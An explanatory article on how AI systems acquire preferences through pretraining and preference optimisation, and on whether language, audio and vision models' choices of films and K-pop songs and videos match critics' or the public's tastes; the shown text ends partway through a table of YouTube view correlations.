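# Whether the Learned Preferences of AI Systems Track Human Media and Aesthetic Tastes

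## How a model acquires preferences and how they are compared with people's

A learned preference is a consistent tendency that an AI system acquires in training rather than from a rule written by a programmer. A chatbot asked to choose between pairs of films will favour some films over others. An image-scoring model ranks one picture above another, and a story generator reuses a handful of names when the request does not specify one. Developers use scoring models to decide which pictures and texts a generator learns to produce, so a scorer's preferences can spread throughout the generator's output. Here, "preference" and "taste" refer to what a system picks, scores highly or produces, and do not imply that it experiences anything.

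Training on human choices began with simulated robots and Atari games and then moved to text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a wide range of requests. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, recorded which answers the contractors preferred, and used those preferences to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Later assistants vary the method but still use its main parts.

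### Where a preference can show

The most direct evidence of a model's preferences is its answer when asked which of two works is better. A general language or vision model used this way, without special training as a scorer, is called a model judge. Its answers can depend on things other than the quality of the works. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys research in which model judges favoured whichever option came first, the longer response, or text from their own model family.

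A preference can also take the form of a score. Developers train reward models to score outputs, usually so that the scores match people's choices. Most reward models return only a number, but a generative reward model writes reasoning or a critique before its verdict. Users of a finished chatbot or image generator normally never see these scores.

A generator's preferences can also appear in its default output, which is what it produces when the request leaves the matter open. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. After training on human preference data, the model often returned the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. Both of the paper's sample stories from the trained model are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Nobody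 asked the model which names it rated highest, and its answer might well have been different. A finding about stated choices is therefore weak evidence about scores or defaults, even within one system.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other media. Whatever is common in that material becomes probable in the model's output, so the model has leanings before any rater judges its output. All later training is called post-training.

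Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates chosen example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Developers next collect preference data, which records the output a rater chose from two or more. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the last stage, preference optimisation, trained the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This stage used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels.

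*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. According to Song, developers increasingly use model judges to supply the preference data, because they are cheaper and more consistent than people. Human taste then influences the generator indirectly, through the judge, and the judge's bias toward long answers is passed on as well.

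*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a reward model's leanings come partly from the language model it is built on, not only from its raters. The researchers used reward models to score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The top answer was "Love" for a reward model built on Gemma and "Freedom" for one built on Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The probabilities that the underlying pretrained models gave to these words differed in the same way.

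The team then trained its own reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. The Gemma and Llama versions came close together only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The test used one-word answers about values, so it doesn't measure aesthetic taste, but it does show that a reward model's scores can reflect a preference that did not come from the raters.

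A lack of variety is also hard to trace to one stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of post-training. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Instruct lost most of its variety during direct preference optimization (DPO). Creative writing had the most variety of any task before post-training, and also showed the sharpest conflict between variety and quality. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares fiction from four successive checkpoints of one model family, and criticizes earlier studies for mostly comparing a pretrained model with a single finished one. That comparison can detect narrowing but can't show which stage caused it.

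### Turning choices into scores

Reward models mostly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise choices into one strength per item. As Sun and Shen (2024) recount in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, it began as a way of handling matches between players. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden strength p above zero, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Researchers usually replace each strength with the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative:

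P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding five to both changes nothing, so a single score on its own has no meaning. Turning the formula round gives the gap that a given split of opinion implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of raters prefer style A to style B, the fitted gap between the two styles' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An 80% majority gives a gap of about 1.39, and an even split gives zero. With thousands of items, training adjusts the scores to make the full set of recorded choices as probable as possible.

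The formula is convenient, but it puts the whole audience on a single scale. If half the raters love gloomy paintings and half detest them, it gives a gloomy painting and a cheerful one equal scores, just as it would if the raters could barely tell the two apart. Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples from text summaries, where annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on another. He also presents two pairs of imitation Mona Lisas and expects more agreement on the pair with a plain difference in quality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests whether a predicted probability near 50% can flag the pairs that divide people. Even a reliable flag would not identify which groups preferred which option.

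Sun and Shen argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly. This is true when a developer generates twenty pictures and keeps the top one, but in preference optimisation the size of the difference between scores also matters.

### What optimisation does to a divided audience

Preference optimisation usually pursues a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is typically the model as SFT left it. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of this problem, which was already known:

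probability of an output = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the generator near its starting point. As β shrinks, differences in reward increasingly determine what it produces.

In the 60/40 example, the gap is about 0.41. Dividing it by β = 0.1 gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 58. If the starting model produces styles A and B equally often, the optimal generator therefore produces about 58 works in style A for every one in style B, or about 98% style A. The table gives the share of style A for other splits and values of β, also from equal starting probabilities.

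| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the spread of opinion. Slocum and colleagues prove the general result and report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. A scorer can therefore correctly predict which style the majority prefers and how large that majority is, while the generator trained on it almost entirely drops the style that 40% of people wanted.

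The starting model also affects the result. If it produced style A only 1% of the time, the same 60% majority and the same β = 0.1 would raise style A to about 37%, still less than half. At β = 1 the figure would be 1.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this kind of imbalance in the starting model. It calls the extreme case, in which minority opinions vanish from the output, preference collapse, and reports the effect in experiments on two small language models. A model's default output therefore reflects both what was common in earlier training and what raters liked, and the two can't be separated from the output alone.

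Researchers describe the penalty's role in ways that seem to conflict. Rafailov and colleagues say it preserves variety and guards against mode collapse, a generator's tendency to return a few similar outputs where many different ones would do. Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of variety. Both have a point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the optimum is to produce the single top-scoring output every time, so any penalty is better than none. But at the usual small weights the penalty preserves very little variety, and raising β to get more also ties the generator more closely to its starting model. Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights for variety and for closeness to the starting model. In their doctor stories, this produced more varied names with far less garbled text than the usual remedy of sampling words more randomly.

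They also concede that exaggerating the majority preference can be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of cases in the preference dataset they used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Exaggerating the majority would then cancel careless errors, as a vote does. This argument is persuasive for questions with a right answer, but much less so for taste, where a rater who prefers the odder of two paintings may have made no mistake.

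The 98% is also a limit, and real training can stop well short of it. Sameness can have sources other than the formula. SFT can reduce the variety of a generator's output, and raters may prefer typical writing, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability.

### Overoptimisation

The narrowing in the 60/40 example would happen even with a perfectly accurate scorer. Overoptimisation begins when further training raises the generator's scores but makes its output worse for people. It happens because the scorer makes errors, and a generator trained to score highly will eventually produce outputs that the scorer overrates.

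Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a generator against a smaller model, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For one method, which generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the gold score followed the curve d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants. That curve is a parabola with its peak at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. Adding the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and worked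 much like stopping early, though the team suspected that this result depended on their settings.

How far a developer can safely optimize a model for a scorer's ratings depends on how many comparisons the scorer has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the gain slowly. If the estimate is taken literally, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would require a trillion.

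Both experiments used a model in place of human judges. Their curves show how a small model's scores diverge from a large one's. The curves would probably have the same shape with human audiences, but neither experiment shows how soon viewers or readers would lose interest.

### Measuring agreement

The most common measure of a scorer or a model judge is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the model picks the item that people picked. Random guessing gives 50% agreement. The figure depends heavily on whether the model is compared with individual votes or with the majority's choice. If raters split 60/40 on every pair, a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with 60% of individual votes and 100% of majority choices.

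No model can beat that 60%, because the remaining votes contradict the majority. Two raters drawn at random from this audience agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Any figure for a model therefore has to be reported with inter-rater agreement, the extent to which human raters agree with one another. Song makes the same point about training, where low agreement among raters limits what a reward model can learn.

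Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy. Because the contractors disagreed, no model could have predicted every choice. If all the disagreement came from pairs that split the contractors evenly, the best possible score would be 72.6%. If every pair split them in the same proportion, it would be about 84%. The reward models were therefore between 0.2 and about 12 percentage points below the best possible score. Their accuracy dropped to 69.6% for contractors outside the training group, which suggests that they had learned some habits particular to that group.

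Researchers often report inter-rater agreement as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and a kappa of one means that they agree perfectly. When one label dominates, kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. Two raters who each approve 90% of stories at random will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of just 0.17. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources, but their kappa on this question was comparatively low.

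Pairwise agreement and kappa both score a model on whether its choices match people's. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) sets a harder test, in which a model must predict what share of annotators will choose a label. This is arguably a better test for taste, since a predicted 60/40 split shows how divided the audience is as well as which option most people prefer.

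### Whose taste serves as the yardstick

Preference data record judgments that people made under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Ouyang and colleagues were frank about this. They wrote that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. A claim that an AI system shares human taste needs a similar label, because researchers compare models with several quite different human records:

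- Critics leave reviews, rankings and prizes. They know a great deal of comparable work, and they also know its reputation.
- Sales and views count what people bought or clicked on. Advertising, price and availability affect the count, and a purchase doesn't show that the buyer liked the work.
- Crowd raters, paid or volunteer, usually compare two outputs side by side and move on. Their votes are a common source of preference data.
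- Trained experts have studied or practised the art concerned. Expert readers, for instance, may be professional writers or students on writing courses.
- General readers have no such training, and are closer to the public that buys most books.

These measures often give different results. A film can sell out and get bad reviews, and a picture that wins a quick vote may bore a painter. A system that agrees closely with one group may therefore not agree with another, and the group it is most likely to match depends on what it learned from. An image reward model fitted to crowd votes is trained to predict crowd taste. A chatbot's pretraining text probably includes many reviews and lists of the best films, so when its choices match the critics', it may be repeating their published verdicts.

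## Which films language models choose

Critics and ticket buyers often favour different films, so a model's choice of films can show whose taste it matches. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight language models, 20,000 times each, which of two films they preferred. When a film that critics admire was paired with one that only sold well, each model usually chose the film that critics admire.

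Language models could plausibly have chosen either blockbusters or the films critics praise. People write far more online about blockbusters than about old art films, so a model whose choices track the amount of discussion should choose blockbusters. If its choices instead track the verdicts in published reviews and lists, it should choose the films critics praise, including those few people have seen.

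### The films and the questions

The critical list came from *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?*, a website that combines critics' lists and ballots into a ranking of 1,000 films. The commercial list was Box Office Mojo's ranking of films by worldwide revenue. The 40 films on both lists are called crossover films here. Jee and Shaw took all of them and added 80 acclaimed-only films, from the top 500 of the critics' ranking, and 80 commercial-only films.

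| Group | Films | In English | Median IMDb rating | Median IMDb votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 40 | 37 | 8.30 | 1,242,591 |
| Acclaimed-only | 80 | 12 | 7.81 | 26,432 |
| Commercial-only | 80 | 69 | 6.98 | 312,582 |

IMDb is an online film database whose users rate films out of ten. The number of votes roughly indicates how widely known a film is, and the rating shows how much its voters liked it. The groups also differ in age, with 46 of the acclaimed-only films released before 1980 and 61 of the commercial-only films released after 2000.

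Each prompt listed two titles with their release years, followed by the question "Which of these two films do you prefer?", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. This forced choice prevented the noncommittal replies that chatbots often give to open questions about their preferences. The order of the two films was random, so a habit of picking the first option could not favour one group. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer.

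Each model answered 4,000 questions in each of five runs. Early questions covered all the films, and later ones concentrated on pairs the model had so far ranked close together and on films near the top of its ranking. A Bradley–Terry model then converted the choices into one strength score per film. To combine the eight models' results, Jee and Shaw expressed these scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a model's scores are spread.

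The researchers had set most of their stability tests in advance. When they asked a model about the same pair of films ten times, it gave its usual answer at least 95.9% of the time on average. Rankings from separate runs had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Replacing "prefer" with "like more" or "closer to your taste" also changed the rankings little, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in the four larger models.

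The choices were also consistent with one another. A model's choices are inconsistent if it picks film X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Coin flips would produce such a loop in 25% of trios, but the models produced one in only 3.8% to 12.7%. These tests show that the preferences are consistent, but a model could be just as consistent if it chose on some simple basis, such as the language of the title.

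### What the models chose

The table gives the share of direct comparisons that the first-named group won. The larger model of each company comes first.

| Model | Acclaimed-only over commercial-only | Crossover over commercial-only | Crossover over acclaimed-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 91.4% | 48.2% |
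| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.1% | 89.0% | 41.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1% | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7% | 85.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3% | 76.6% | 46.3% |

The five highest-ranked films overall were *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*. The first two are crossover films and the others are acclaimed-only. The bottom five included *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*. They also included one film from the critics' list, the Brazilian *Twenty Years Later* (1984), perhaps because its English title is easy to mistake for a sequel's.

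Matching films of similar strength probably pulled the percentages closer to 50% than random pairing would have. Each model also judged its own set of pairs, so the fitted strengths are a safer basis for comparing models. By that measure, Mistral Large 3 had the widest gap between acclaimed-only and commercial-only films, although GPT-5.4 has the highest percentage in the table.

In all four families, the larger model favoured the acclaimed-only films more strongly than the smaller one did, on both measures. Larger models' better knowledge of obscure films may explain part of this, but not all of it. If it were the whole explanation, size should make little difference when a crossover film meets a commercial-only film, since even a small model has probably learned a lot about a film like *The Godfather*. In those match-ups, the crossover films' share changed by less than one percentage point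 in the OpenAI and Mistral families, but from the smaller model to the larger it rose by 11.5 points in Anthropic's family and by 8.5 in Alibaba's Qwen family.

Even the OpenAI and Mistral results are weaker support than they look, because the small models already chose the crossover film about 90% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The two models from each company may also differ in more than size. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from different releases.

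Jee and Shaw expected crossover films to beat acclaimed-only films, but they found no consistent pattern. They describe Mistral Large 3's 41.2% as not statistically significant, which is easy to misread as a tie. They also report that GPT-5.4's 52.7% differs from an even split at p < 0.001, which would require more than 3,000 comparisons. With a similar number of comparisons, Mistral Large 3's 41.2% would be far outside the range expected by chance. It would be nonsignificant in an ordinary two-sided test only if the model had made fewer than about 125 comparisons.

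The test was therefore almost certainly one-sided, checking only whether crossover films won more than half the time. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus probably did favour the acclaimed-only films in these comparisons. The significance levels in general look stronger than they should, because a model asked about the same pair in two runs nearly always gives the same answer, and the test counts the second answer as new evidence.

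### Critics, ordinary raters or both

Acclaimed films differ from commercial ones in age, fame and audience ratings, and any of these could explain the models' choices. Jee and Shaw tried to separate them with four regressions, which estimate how much each feature adds to a film's score while holding the other features constant. The first included only the film's group, and each later one added a feature. The middle three columns show gaps in standard deviations.

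| Features included | Acclaimed-only minus crossover | Commercial-only minus crossover | Acclaimed-only minus commercial-only | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | −0.22 | −1.19 | 0.97 | 27.0% |
| Group, era | −0.14 | −1.14 | 1.00 | 30.0% |
| Group, era, IMDb votes | +0.64 | −0.80 | 1.44 | 40.5% |
| Group, era, IMDb votes, IMDb rating | +0.55 | −0.15 | 0.70 | 54.0% |

Era made almost no difference to the gap between acclaimed-only and commercial-only films. Films from before 1960 scored lower than later ones with otherwise similar features, so the models were not simply choosing older films.

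Controlling for the number of votes widened the gap to 1.44. Other things being equal, the models favoured films with more votes, and the typical commercial-only film had about 12 times as many as the typical acclaimed-only film. The acclaimed films were ahead despite having fewer votes, so fame can't explain their lead.

Adding the IMDb rating then cut the gap to 0.70, because IMDb users also rated the acclaimed films higher. The rating was the strongest predictor in the final regression, with a coefficient of 0.71. If this means 0.71 standard deviations per rating point, as the other figures suggest, the difference of 0.83 points between the two groups' median user ratings corresponds to about 0.59, a large part of the original gap of 0.97.

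The models' choices therefore match the tastes of both critics and IMDb users, but it is hard to say how much each group contributes. For obscure films, IMDb ratings may not be a good measure of popular taste, because the people who find and rate a Bengali film from 1955 are probably enthusiasts who read criticism. The regressions also treat critical acclaim as yes or no, while ratings vary by fractions of a point. A finer measure of acclaim, such as a film's position in the critics' ranking, might account for some of the effect that the regressions attribute to ratings.

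The last row of the table, which compares crossover and commercial-only films, raises a bigger difficulty. Both groups were box-office successes, but only the crossover films are on the critics' list. With era, votes and ratings held constant, the gap between them is just 0.15, so critical acclaim added very little among hits that IMDb users rated equally highly. The larger gap of 0.70 is between acclaimed-only and commercial-only films, which differ in both critical acclaim and commercial success.

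Films with neither acclaim nor large revenue would help to separate the two explanations, but the study included none. If the models also chose such films over blockbusters of similar rating and fame, they would be avoiding commercial success rather than following critics.

Even the gap of 0.15 is uncertain. The regressions use 1,600 scores, but these come from only 200 films, each scored by eight models that often agree. The standard errors treat the scores as independent. In the worst case, where all the models err in the same direction on each film, the correct standard errors would be nearly three times as large. The 0.15 gap would then be indistinguishable from zero, but the effect of the IMDb rating would still be clear.

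Crossover films scored slightly higher than acclaimed-only films until the regression included votes, which reversed the order. This reversal also needs caution. The typical crossover film has 47 times as many votes as the typical acclaimed-only film, so probably few pairs have similar numbers of votes. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the effect of votes follows the same line across that whole range.

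Jee and Shaw offer three possible explanations for the change. Commercial success may add nothing once a film has critical approval. The models may know too little about the acclaimed-only films, and so give them lower raw scores than the critics' praise would justify. Or the models may mark a film down for making money, though Jee and Shaw treat this explanation as speculative.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* that cultural taste follows social position and that people assert their own tastes largely by rejecting other people's. The sociologist Bethany Bryson later extended the argument, describing how people reject the music of low-status groups. Critics who admire little-known films may likewise dismiss blockbusters, and a model could learn both attitudes. Either one would lead it to choose a little-known film over a blockbuster.

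The models' choices may reflect the taste of professionals and university graduates. Jee and Shaw cite British survey research that found the audience for art-house cinema concentrated in these groups, who probably also write most of the reviews, syllabuses and scholarship about it. They therefore see the result as evidence of a division within the dominant culture, between educated and mass taste. The result doesn't fit well with the more familiar complaint that models favour whatever is Western and widely known, because Hollywood blockbusters are both.

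### Preferring a film and recommending it

In a comparison on the four larger models, Jee and Shaw used a fourth wording that asked what film the model would recommend to a general audience. The rankings changed sharply. Their average correlation with the same model's stated preferences was about 0.26 to 0.31, compared with roughly 0.85 between the different preference wordings.

A chatbot's stated preference for *Pather Panchali* is therefore poor evidence that it will suggest the film to a family choosing something to watch. The correlation shows that the order changed but not which films moved up, though more accessible films are the natural guess. Many real requests also don't clearly match either wording. Someone who asks what is worth seeing this weekend could want the best film or the one they would most enjoy. Jee and Shaw warn that the critics' preferences may influence answers to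 such questions without the user noticing.

When asked which film it prefers, a model that has never watched a film may answer with the one it judges better, which would lead it to agree with critics. None of the wordings asked directly which film was better, so the study can't distinguish a preference from a judgment of quality. It also used only one wording to ask for recommendations, and another might have produced a different ranking.

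### Comparison with people and with other arts

No people were given the same choices, so the study can't show that the models favour acclaimed films more than the public does. The IMDb ratings suggest that viewers who have seen both kinds of film might often agree with the models. But most people have not seen most of the acclaimed-only films, and many would presumably choose the film they knew.

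*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models directly with people on musical genres, using a 2012 US survey that asked people whether they liked each of 17 genres. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the age, sex, race, education, income and other details of 9,249 respondents, and had the models answer as those people. The real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, and the models' figures were 16 to 22 percentage points higher.

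The models overestimated how many people liked "unpopular" genres, those with almost no presence on the US singles chart, by 20 to 32 points, compared with 9 to 13 for other genres. About 19% of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents. This somewhat resembles the film results, where the models favoured work with a smaller public, but prestige does not explain it well. The models also greatly overestimated how many people liked country music, a chart genre, while their figures for opera were within five points of the real one. The "unpopular" genres also included classic rock, which 51% of people liked.

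The models were also poor at predicting which tastes go together. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre was associated with liking another, across all 136 pairs of genres. The associations in the models' answers correlated at just 0.06 with those in the survey. For example, people who liked classic rock often liked blues too, but that link almost disappeared in the simulated answers. A model can therefore make plausible individual choices without reproducing any real group's combination of tastes.

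In that test, unlike in the film study, the models answered as other people, and the yes-or-no questions let them approve of everything, which a forced choice prevents. The test still shows why a human sample matters, because without the survey figures for comparison, the simulated answers could have passed for ordinary enthusiasm about music.

The models may also have favoured the acclaimed films partly because most are not in English. The regressions controlled for era but not for language, and 68 of the 80 acclaimed-only films are not in English, compared with 11 of the commercial-only films. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence of the opposite preference, at least in music. When asked to rate aspects of different countries' musical cultures, earlier models gave Western countries, especially the United States, the highest ratings on almost everything except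 tradition.

A model can evidently rank a country's culture low and still choose particular works from that country. The critics' list may explain some of the difference, because it draws on English-language sources and leans toward Western European and North American cinema. The Japanese and Indian films on it are those that English-speaking critics already admire. Jee and Shaw also asked every question in English, and suggest repeating the test in other languages and with critics' lists from outside the West.

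It is also unknown which stage of training produced these choices. The models may have learned the critics' preferences from reviews during pretraining, or post-training may have rewarded answers that educated raters found discerning. Research on OLMo, a more open family of models, gives some support to the importance of pretraining, though it addressed a different question. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked two OLMo models which of two things was more popular. OLMo's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it.

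For 400 works of art, the larger model's popularity ranking correlated at 0.78 with the number of mentions. Half of these works were among the most mentioned in the sample and half among the least, which makes a high correlation more likely. Among the 200 most mentioned, the correlation was 0.39. Judgments of popularity thus depend partly on how often a work appears in the training text. The models given the film questions were asked about preference instead, and they often chose the less famous film. Asking an open model the film questions before and after each stage of post-training would help show where that preference comes from.

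The choices are also hard to interpret because the models saw only each film's title and year. They could draw only on what they had learned about the film, including its reputation. *What is Good?* (2026), a comparable study of books, has a similar problem. It examines a model's ideas of literary quality using 30 published texts at six levels, from the openings of novels such as *Beloved* and *Mrs Dalloway* down to anonymous forum posts. The model could read the prose, but it also saw the attributions, so a high opinion of the opening of *Beloved* might reflect Toni Morrison's name as much as her sentences.

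Jee and Shaw propose testing films with the titles and years removed, or with plot summaries added. If the preference for acclaimed films disappeared when a model could no longer recognise them, reputation would be the likely cause. If the preference remained, the models might be responding to something in the stories, although a model would probably still recognise *The Godfather* from a detailed summary.

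## How models rank K-pop songs and music videos

The models in the film study chose from titles and years, so reputation may have decided the result. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had models compare the works themselves, without titles, chart positions or view counts. Audio-language models, which take in sound as well as text, compared Korean pop (K-pop) songs, and vision-language models compared music videos without sound. The video models agreed with one another much more than the audio models did. The study did not have people make the same comparisons.

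Models compared 373 songs and 278 official videos from 14 girl groups, with at most 30 of each per group. They compared works only within a group, so a work couldn't win because its group was more famous. The instructions named the group and told the model to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan of it. They also listed things to attend to, such as melody and production for songs or choreography and camera work for videos, and asked which work was better, so the answers are prompted judgments of quality. Models were told not to guess the titles, but they could still recognise a hit, since a chorus often repeats the title.

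### Measuring agreement among several rankings

Each model compared every pair of works in a group ten times, five times in each order. This balance means that a model that always picked the first work would give all the works the same score. A work earned one point for each win, and its total determined its rank for that model. A group of 30 songs had 435 pairs, so each model made 4,350 comparisons, and a song could earn at most 290 points.

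Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings agree. Each work's total is the sum of the ranks that all the rankers gave it. W is the variance of these totals divided by the variance they would have if all the rankings were identical, so perfect agreement gives a W of 1.

Unrelated rankings give a W of about 1/m by chance, where m is the number of rankings. If the ranks in a single ranking have variance v, the totals of m unrelated rankings have a variance of about mv, while the totals of m identical rankings have a variance of m²v. Dividing the first variance by the second gives about 1/m. This is 0.167 for the six audio configurations and 0.036 for the 28 video configurations, so their W values can't be compared directly.

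The average correlation between pairs of rankers has no such dependence on the size of the panel, and it can be calculated from W:

mean pairwise correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The correlation is Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. For the audio group with the highest W, it is (6 × 0.427 − 1) / 5, or 0.31.

| | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 6 | 28 |
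| W across the 14 groups | 0.137 to 0.427 | 0.470 to 0.769 |
| W expected by chance | 0.167 | 0.036 |
| Mean pairwise correlation | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Average over groups | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The difference between audio and video is clearer after the conversion. The two ranges of W almost touch, but the lowest video correlation is well above the highest audio correlation. Agreement among audio models was not statistically significant for three groups, and for one of them, Hearts2Hearts, W was below chance.

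The Thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, which reasons before it answers, lowered the audio average considerably. Its average correlation with the other five audio configurations, including the Instruct version of the same model, was slightly negative. Without it, the audio average would be 0.27, still below that of every video group. One audio configuration ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second of 30 songs, while two others ranked it last. The video models, by contrast, gave IVE's "HEYA" an average rank of 2.5 among 23 videos.

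### Variants of the same model

The 28 video configurations come from five model families and only 16 underlying models, most of which appear both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The six audio configurations come from two families, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. The significance tests treat these related configurations as independent, so they overstate the evidence for a shared preference.

But shared model families don't explain why the video models agreed more than the audio models. Pairs from the same family make up 7 of the 15 audio pairs (47%) but only 102 of the 378 video pairs (27%). Even if every same-family video pair had agreed perfectly, the other video pairs would have to average about 0.41 to produce the overall average of 0.57, compared with 0.13 for audio pairs from different families.

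Because different models judged the songs and the videos, the gap could mean that musical quality is harder to agree on, or that audio models are worse at detecting it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, found signs of the second. They tested five open audio models on pairs of 12-second AI-generated clips, playing each pair in both orders. The four smaller models picked the same position both times, and therefore a different clip, in 69% to 99% of pairs. Qwen3-Omni did so in 25% of pairs and its Thinking version in 40%. When the clips came from full songs, Qwen3-Omni's figure was 54%, about what random choice would produce.

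If Qwen3-Omni was equally sensitive to order in the K-pop comparisons, some of the disagreement among audio models was noise rather than a difference in taste. Averaging over both orders reduces this noise. On the same pairs of songs, Qwen3-Omni's averaged preference matched the experts' 67% of the time.

### Songs, videos and YouTube views

Songs that the audio models ranked highly did not usually have videos that the video models ranked highly. Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 across all pairings of an audio and a video configuration, and the highest was only 0.29. When they averaged the models' ranks into one song ranking and one video ranking per group, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 for NMIXX to 0.48 for TWICE.

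Only the TWICE result was significant (p = 0.007), and it would not pass a strict correction for 14 tests, which requires p below 0.0036. Even for TWICE, "YES or YES" ranked first as a song and 20th as a video. A weak link may still exist, since 11 of the 14 correlations were positive and the audio rankings are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction for noise, which treats all disagreement among models as error, would raise the average correlation from 0.06 to roughly 0.2.

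Wang and colleagues compared the combined video ranking with YouTube views for three groups. They took the view counts from archived copies of the YouTube pages saved about a week after each video's release, so that older videos would not have an advantage. They found usable copies for 64 of the 76 videos.

| Group | Videos | Correlation with views after about 7 days | Same, controlling for release date | After about 30 days (videos) |
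|---|---|---|---|---|
| aespa | 19 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 (11) |
| IVE | 19 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.42 (13) |
| TWICE | 26 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.37 (22) |

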